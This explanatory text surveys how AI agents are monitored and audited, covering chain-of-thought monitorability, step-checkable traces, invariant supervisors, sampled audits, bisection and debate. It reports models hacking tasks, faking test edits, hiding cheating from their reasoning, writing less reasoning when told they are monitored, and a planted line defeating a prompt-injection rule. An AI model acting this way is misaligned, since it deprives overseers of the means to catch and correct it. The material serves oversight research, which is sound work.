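A log of actions doesn't always show why an agent acted. For example, an edit to a test file may correct a real error or fake a result. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, known as a chain of thought, can show which the agent intended. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated their plans openly, even writing "Let's hack" before subverting a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the investigation.

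In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. They conclude that the conditions that current oversight depends on are likely to weaken unless developers intervene. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes reasoning text as the most informative signal available today. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. According to the institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about whether action monitoring, with added safeguards such as blocking suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about whether future models will reason in internal states that people can't read.

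Penalties can make an agent's written reasoning a less reliable record, as with the agent described earlier that learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning. A principal can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but basing penalties on it during training teaches the model to write something else. Even if penalties ignore the reasoning, it may still become less useful for monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other causes, including badly specified rewards and training that accidentally grades the reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that models increasingly perform well with little or no written reasoning.

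OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to change how they wrote their reasoning. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra managed this in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When told that its reasoning was monitored, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no reasoning.

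OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, but based this largely on tests that instructed it to do so. It found no sign that Astra concealed hidden reasoning within ordinary text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The results therefore show that the record can fail, but do not establish that Astra ordinarily hides its plans. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

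For deterrence, it matters whether the agent can choose when to leave out its reasoning. Suppose an audit catches 80% of fakes when the log includes reasoning text and 40% when it doesn't. If the text happened to be missing from half of all fakes, d would average 0.6 and the principal would have to audit about 17% of runs. But if the agent can omit its reasoning whenever it fakes, d is always 0.4 and the principal has to audit 25%. If a model can do this, it is safer to set the audit rate using the detection rate from actions alone, and to treat any extra detection from the reasoning as a bonus.

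Readable reasoning also costs money. OpenAI research, as reported by Inc. Russia, found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. The rule for logging also applies to written reasoning. If the text raises d from 0.4 to 0.8 in the coding example, it is worth up to $2.50 per run.

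### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

Text is cheap to store. A run of 64,000 tokens takes up roughly 0.3 megabytes, so keeping it for a year costs far less than a cent at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Keeping a copy of the project so that an auditor can repeat the run would cost more, about $0.24 a year for one gigabyte, but that is still well below the $2.50 that a fuller log saves.

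Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behaviour, but storing logs doesn't guarantee that it can be reproduced. Du and Chen note that an exact replay requires the same model weights and software, as well as controlled randomness. A principal who rents a model from another company may lack all three, and would then have to repeat the run many times and compare the results statistically.

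Full logs can contain customer records, passwords and private messages, and keeping them may conflict with laws that require organisations to hold as little personal data as possible. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive details, encrypting entries or storing hashes, but they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. In Zhao's email example, the gateway stores only the hash of each attachment, so an auditor can confirm that the agent sent the approved file without the gateway keeping another copy of it.

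Reviewers' time is likely to be the largest cost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand, and that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers' human reviewers already examine only part of what automatic monitors flag during training.

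Language models can read the logs instead, but they often fail to find the decisive entry. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems on which the best such methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%. A log saves the most audit work when the auditor can go straight to the relevant entries, such as every change to a test file and the approval that covered it, or when software can check each step.

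## Traces that can be checked step by step

A locally checkable trace is a record of a run divided into steps. A program or a reviewer can verify each step using only that step and a small, fixed amount of context. If software checks every step, random audits only have to deter the violations those checks miss.

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer asks to return a pair of opened headphones. At each step, the agent records its conclusion and the entry it relied on.

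| Step | What the agent records | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | Customer 118 | The email address in the request and in the customer record |
| 2. Find the order | Order 4471, $80, delivered 12 days ago | The order record and the customer number |
| 3. Read the policy | Opened items: 30 days, 10% fee | The current policy entry |
| 4. Check eligibility | Eligible | 12 days is less than 30 |
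| 5. Issue the refund | $72, citing steps 2 to 4 | $80 minus 10% is $72 |
| 6. Reply | "We have refunded $72" | The amount in the payment record |

To verify step 5, the checker needs only the price, the fee, the eligibility result and one calculation. If the agent had recorded only "refund approved, $72", an auditor would have to reconstruct the whole case.

### What step checks catch

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies a similar procedure to a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent handled each case correctly, and a program then copied these runs and inserted one fault into each copy. Two checkers examined 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, and 100 correct ones. One was a program with eight fixed rules, and the other was a 14-billion-parameter language model told to check each step.

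| Fault | Caught by the eight rules | Caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 96% |
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | 0% | 100% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 18% |

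Neither checker flagged a correct run, although 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. The same language model did much worse when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six faults left the reply unchanged, and the model flagged those runs as often as the correct runs they came from.

The rules missed two types of fault because none required the agent to read the policy and none examined the reply. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the steps in a set order. The new rule caught all 50 runs that skipped the policy, but when a language model ran the desk, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those 27 may have contained real faults.

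Artificial faults are also easier to catch than natural ones. When the agent was a language model, the step-checking model flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that the rules or the final outcome showed to be faulty.

### What step checks miss

A step check covers only what is in the trace. If the refund agent sends a second payment by another route and doesn't record it, every recorded step still passes. Finding such omissions requires a complete record that the agent doesn't control.

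The agent can also calculate correctly from a false input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for detecting this on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with planted text. One rule flagged a bank transfer unless the recipient had appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, it flagged 70% of successful attacks and 24% of harmless runs. A simpler rule, which in effect flagged every payment, flagged 79% of successful attacks and 44% of harmless runs.

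An attacker could defeat the better rule by planting one line that looked like an entry in the account data, which cleared 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to accept a recipient only if the recipient's details came from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line stopped working, and the rule still flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. An attacker who can forge a lookup, or take over the tool that answers it, could still get through.

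Many existing traces lack the information such rules need. None of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the information, any approval, and the state before and after. If the trace includes times, a rule can accept consent given 12 hours before a data export and reject consent given 48 hours before.

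Other rules require judgement, for example about whether the customer damaged the headphones. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged 24% of unsafe runs and 16% of safe ones in a collection where most of the harm lay in content, such as unsafe advice or leaked private information. *Lean4Agent* (2026) therefore uses three kinds of check: formal logic where a program can decide the question, ordinary code for facts such as whether a web address works, and a language model for conditions expressed only in words. The language model's checks are harder to validate. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic verifiers agreed with people less often about an agent's process than about its outcome, because judgements of process are more subjective.

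Even an accurate trace can make a harmful run look routine. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that sends the requested presentation to the requested group. A judge that reads only the trace sees an ordinary internal email and reports no harm. Removing the agent's own commentary from the trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent still chose which tools to call.

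### Checking the shared state before each change

Steps that are each permitted can together produce a result that is not. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

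Sterling's design prevents this by giving a supervising program sole control over the shared state:

1. Each agent sees only the part of the state that it needs, and proposes a change.
2. The supervising program sees the whole state. It checks the proposal against a list of invariants, which are statements that must always be true, such as "total spending is at most $100,000".
3. If every invariant would still hold, the program makes the change and logs the new state with a proof that the invariants hold. Otherwise it refuses and logs which invariant the change would have broken.

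In the budget example, the program refuses whichever purchase comes second. Sterling proves that no series of proposals can break an invariant, even if the agents are malicious. Each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, and entries are never changed or removed.

The design also helps when an agent relies on outdated information. One of Sterling's applications concerns drug tests covered by a public health programme in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days can have three detailed tests in 90 days, but a new positive result reduces this to one in seven days. A billing agent that still had the old status would approve a second test that the programme won't pay for. The supervising program has the new result and rejects the test.

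The proof covers only the invariants someone has written down. If the shop's list doesn't limit one customer's total refunds, an agent can approve many small ones. Sterling also leaves the accuracy of information from outside the system to other software, and allows human supervisors to approve changes that break an invariant. Because real software has bugs, Sterling also recommends a separate layer of monitoring. *Proof of Execution* (2026) takes a related approach to individual actions. A validator checks each action's contract, trace and record against a fixed set of invariants, and the system issues a certificate only if they all hold.

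### When step checks can replace random audits

Suppose software checks each of the 200 steps in a run by the coding agent. Because it checks every run, it can deter violations even if the checks are unreliable. With a penalty of 10 units, a check that catches one fake in ten is enough to deter a fake that gains the agent 1 unit.

The agent may still profit from violations that pass every check. If the most it can gain from one of these is g_r, random audits have to deter only that gain, and the lowest audit rate falls from g / (d × F) to

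p = g_r / (d × F).

If a run has n steps and each check costs v, the principal's total cost per run is

n × v + c × g_r / (d × F).

Step checks therefore save money when

n × v < c × (g − g_r) / (d × F).

The table applies this to the coding agent, with 200 checks at $0.001 each. These figures, like the others for this agent, are original calculations.

| Gain from violations that pass every check (g_r) | Audit rate | Step checks per run | Audits per run | Total per run |
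|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 |
| 0.2 | 2.5% | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | $0.20 | $1.25 | $1.45 |
| 0.92 | 11.5% | $0.20 | $2.30 | $2.50 |
| 1 | 12.5% | $0.20 | $2.50 | $2.70 |

If g_r is 0.2, step checks and audits together cost $0.70 per run, compared with $2.50 for random audits alone. The advantage disappears when g_r reaches 0.92, because the agent can move almost all its gain into the unchecked part of its work. A refund agent that can no longer inflate an amount might invent a reason for the refund. The principal can't observe g_r directly, so it still needs some random audits to find out whether violations are getting past the checks.

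As with better logs, the saving is greater when the penalty cap is low. At a cap of 2 units and a g_r of 0.2, step checks cut the total from $12.50 to $2.70 per run, provided they catch at least half of the violations they are meant to.

But violations that pass every step check may also be harder for an auditor to find. If audits catch only 40% of them instead of 80%, the total at a g_r of 0.2 rises from $0.70 to $1.20, and the advantage ends at a g_r of 0.46.

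False alarms can also remove the saving, because each run contains so many checks. If a check wrongly flags one honest step in 1,000, 200 checks flag about 18% of honest runs. Auditing all these runs would add $3.63 per run, more than the cost of random audits alone. At a g_r of 0.2, the checks break even only if they raise at most about one false alarm per 2,100 honest steps.

### What step checks cost in practice

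Fixed rules take almost no time to run. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured 0.03 to 0.4 milliseconds for checks written in code, so 200 of them would take less than a tenth of a second. Checks by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds. In *Sapien* (2026), comparing an action with a policy took less than a millisecond, and intercepting and logging it added another 15 to 45 milliseconds on one benchmark. After a refusal, however, the agent took an average of 4 to 11 seconds to propose another action.

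A price of $0.001 per check is realistic for a small language model with a short prompt. In *PowerLens* (2026), a system that adjusts a phone's power settings, one verification call had about 2,500 input tokens, cost $0.0009 and took 2.4 seconds. At that speed, checking 200 steps one after another would take eight minutes. The principal can run the checks in parallel after the agent has finished, but that is too late to stop a harmful step.

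Checking only the important actions reduces cost and delay. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that examines an airline agent's actions before they change anything. The verifier added $1.38 to $3.19 to the total cost of 200 simulated conversations, depending on the model, or about 0.7 to 1.6 cents per conversation. Conversations took 13 to 45 seconds longer on average. By contrast, tasks took about 5.5 to 5.8 times as long with *PolicyGuide* (2026), which follows the whole workflow and repeatedly calls a verifier.

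More thorough checks cost even more. *VeriCUA* (2026) makes tens of tool and model calls to verify one run, which costs about ten times as much as asking a model for a single judgement. Its verifier abstains when the recording contains no evidence about a requirement. Verification can also save money if it corrects an agent early. The cost formula in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) includes a saving for coding runs that a verifier shortens by checking steps along the way. A principal who judges only finished attempts pays for every attempt in full.

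### Checking a sample of steps

If only a person can verify a step, checking every step is too expensive. At $80 an hour and 30 seconds per step, checking a 200-step trace would cost about $133. A reviewer could instead check 20 steps, chosen at random after the agent has finished the trace, for about $13.

If one step in 200 is false, 20 random checks have a 10% chance of finding it. If a false result forces the agent to falsify 20 steps, the same 20 checks find at least one of them about 89% of the time:

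1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181) ≈ 0.89.

A 10% chance of detection deters faking. If only one step in a run is false, the reviewer has to check 20 steps in every run to reach that chance, which costs far more than random audits of whole runs. But if every lie requires 20 false steps, checking one random step per run gives the same chance for about $0.67.

A principal can try to design traces in which one lie makes several checks fail, for example by requiring a reported return to match the courier's scan, the warehouse record and the stock count. Each step has to match separate evidence, because steps that only repeat a false figure will pass their own checks.

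*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies this mathematically for tasks that rely on answers from people or a database. It calls a task robust if changing a small fraction of those answers can't change the result. To produce a false result on a robust task, an agent must falsify more than that fraction, so a verifier can find the deception by looking up a few answers. The number needed depends mainly on the fraction, and hardly at all on how many answers the task uses. The agent must also prove that it combined the answers correctly.

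No such method works for every task. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. This is true of refund decisions, because one false eligibility check can reverse them. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

### An experiment with typed claims

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) combined random audits with random checks of individual claims. GPT-4.1 played a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed a trade and attached four claims in a fixed format: its intent, whether the risk was within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes was within bounds, and its confidence. The manager audited each proposal with probability q, and each audit compared B of the four claims with the truth.

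The trader gained V if the manager approved a forbidden trade, but lost L instead if an audit caught it. As with the exaggerated claims that Ertemel studied, the expected gain from misreporting falls to zero when the overall probability of being audited and caught reaches V / (V + L), ignoring the cost of writing the claims. Bańka and Chudziak tested three combinations of V and L with an audit rate of 30%.

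| Gain (V) | Loss (L) | Detection probability needed to deter | Share of approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

The detection probability can't exceed the 30% audit rate, so by this condition audits could have deterred cheating only in the last case. Yet few approved trades broke the rules in any of the cases. In the first case, the share of approved trades that broke the rules stayed below 1% even when the manager never audited. The most likely explanation is that the trader mostly reported truthfully and the manager rejected trades whose claims showed a problem.

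The number of claims checked made little difference either. The share of approved trades that broke the rules was 0.6% with one claim per audit, 1.2% with two and 1.0% with all four. Bańka and Chudziak see this as evidence that the prospect of a single random check can deter misreporting. But no audit of a single claim failed. If one of the four claims were false, checking one claim per audit would catch it at most 7.5% of the time, too rarely to deter cheating under any of the three combinations.

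Typed claims did help honest traders. About half of the trades were close to the limits but allowed. The manager approved more than 96% of these when they came with claims. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. Part of this difference was built into the simulation, because the manager's rules required it to reject unclear proposals that came without claims.

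Audits in the simulation never made mistakes, and each interaction lasted only one round. Bańka and Chudziak also didn't test a trader that explained itself in ordinary text without typed claims, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a checkable format from the benefit of giving the manager more information.

### Settling a dispute by checking one step

A second agent can help the principal find the step to check. Suppose two agents carry out the same 1,024-step task from the same starting point and reach different results. A referee asks both for their state after step 512. If the states match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part, and after 10 rounds only one step remains. The referee carries out that step and sees which agent got it wrong.

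This method is called bisection. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for clients who hire outside companies to train and run AI models. The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. If all of them give the same false answer, no dispute arises and the method doesn't catch the error.

Honest companies must also produce exactly the same numbers, but different computer chips often produce different ones. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the calculations, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower. Including running everything twice, they put the total at less than ten times the original computation. Mathematical proofs of correct execution take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original.

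However, two honest AI agents may take different steps toward the same goal, because models choose words partly at random and websites change. Bisection therefore works better for checking the software that executes an agent's recorded steps than for checking the agent's choices. *AGNT2* (2026) proposes using it this way for agents that trade services on a blockchain. A dispute can start only after the system has confirmed that the relevant data is available. The design has not yet been built and benchmarked.

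Debate doesn't need two identical runs. One AI model writes out all the steps of its work, and a second tries to find a mistake. The verifier checks only the step the second model points to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. They call the method doubly efficient because the honest model does little more work than the task itself requires, and the verifier does far less.

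Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that the verifier needs to read only 13 bits for a computation with 1,024 simple logical operations: 10 to identify the disputed operation, and 3 for its two inputs and its output. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability.

Human judgement makes disputes harder to settle, because people give different answers to the same question. In an example from the 2023 paper, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study as flawed. It predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the second model disputes the prediction, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

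The result holds only if small errors in such predictions can't add up to a different conclusion. In the 2023 paper, a number K measures this sensitivity, and the number of judgements needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can still be far too large to be practical.

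Debate also requires a trace that people could verify in full given enough time, and models that accurately predict human judgements. Chen and colleagues doubt that two models will be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful. Two copies of the same model might both overlook a mistake, or learn to ignore each other's violations. A dishonest model can also construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent too long to find. The opponent then can't name a false step, so the verifier has nothing to check.
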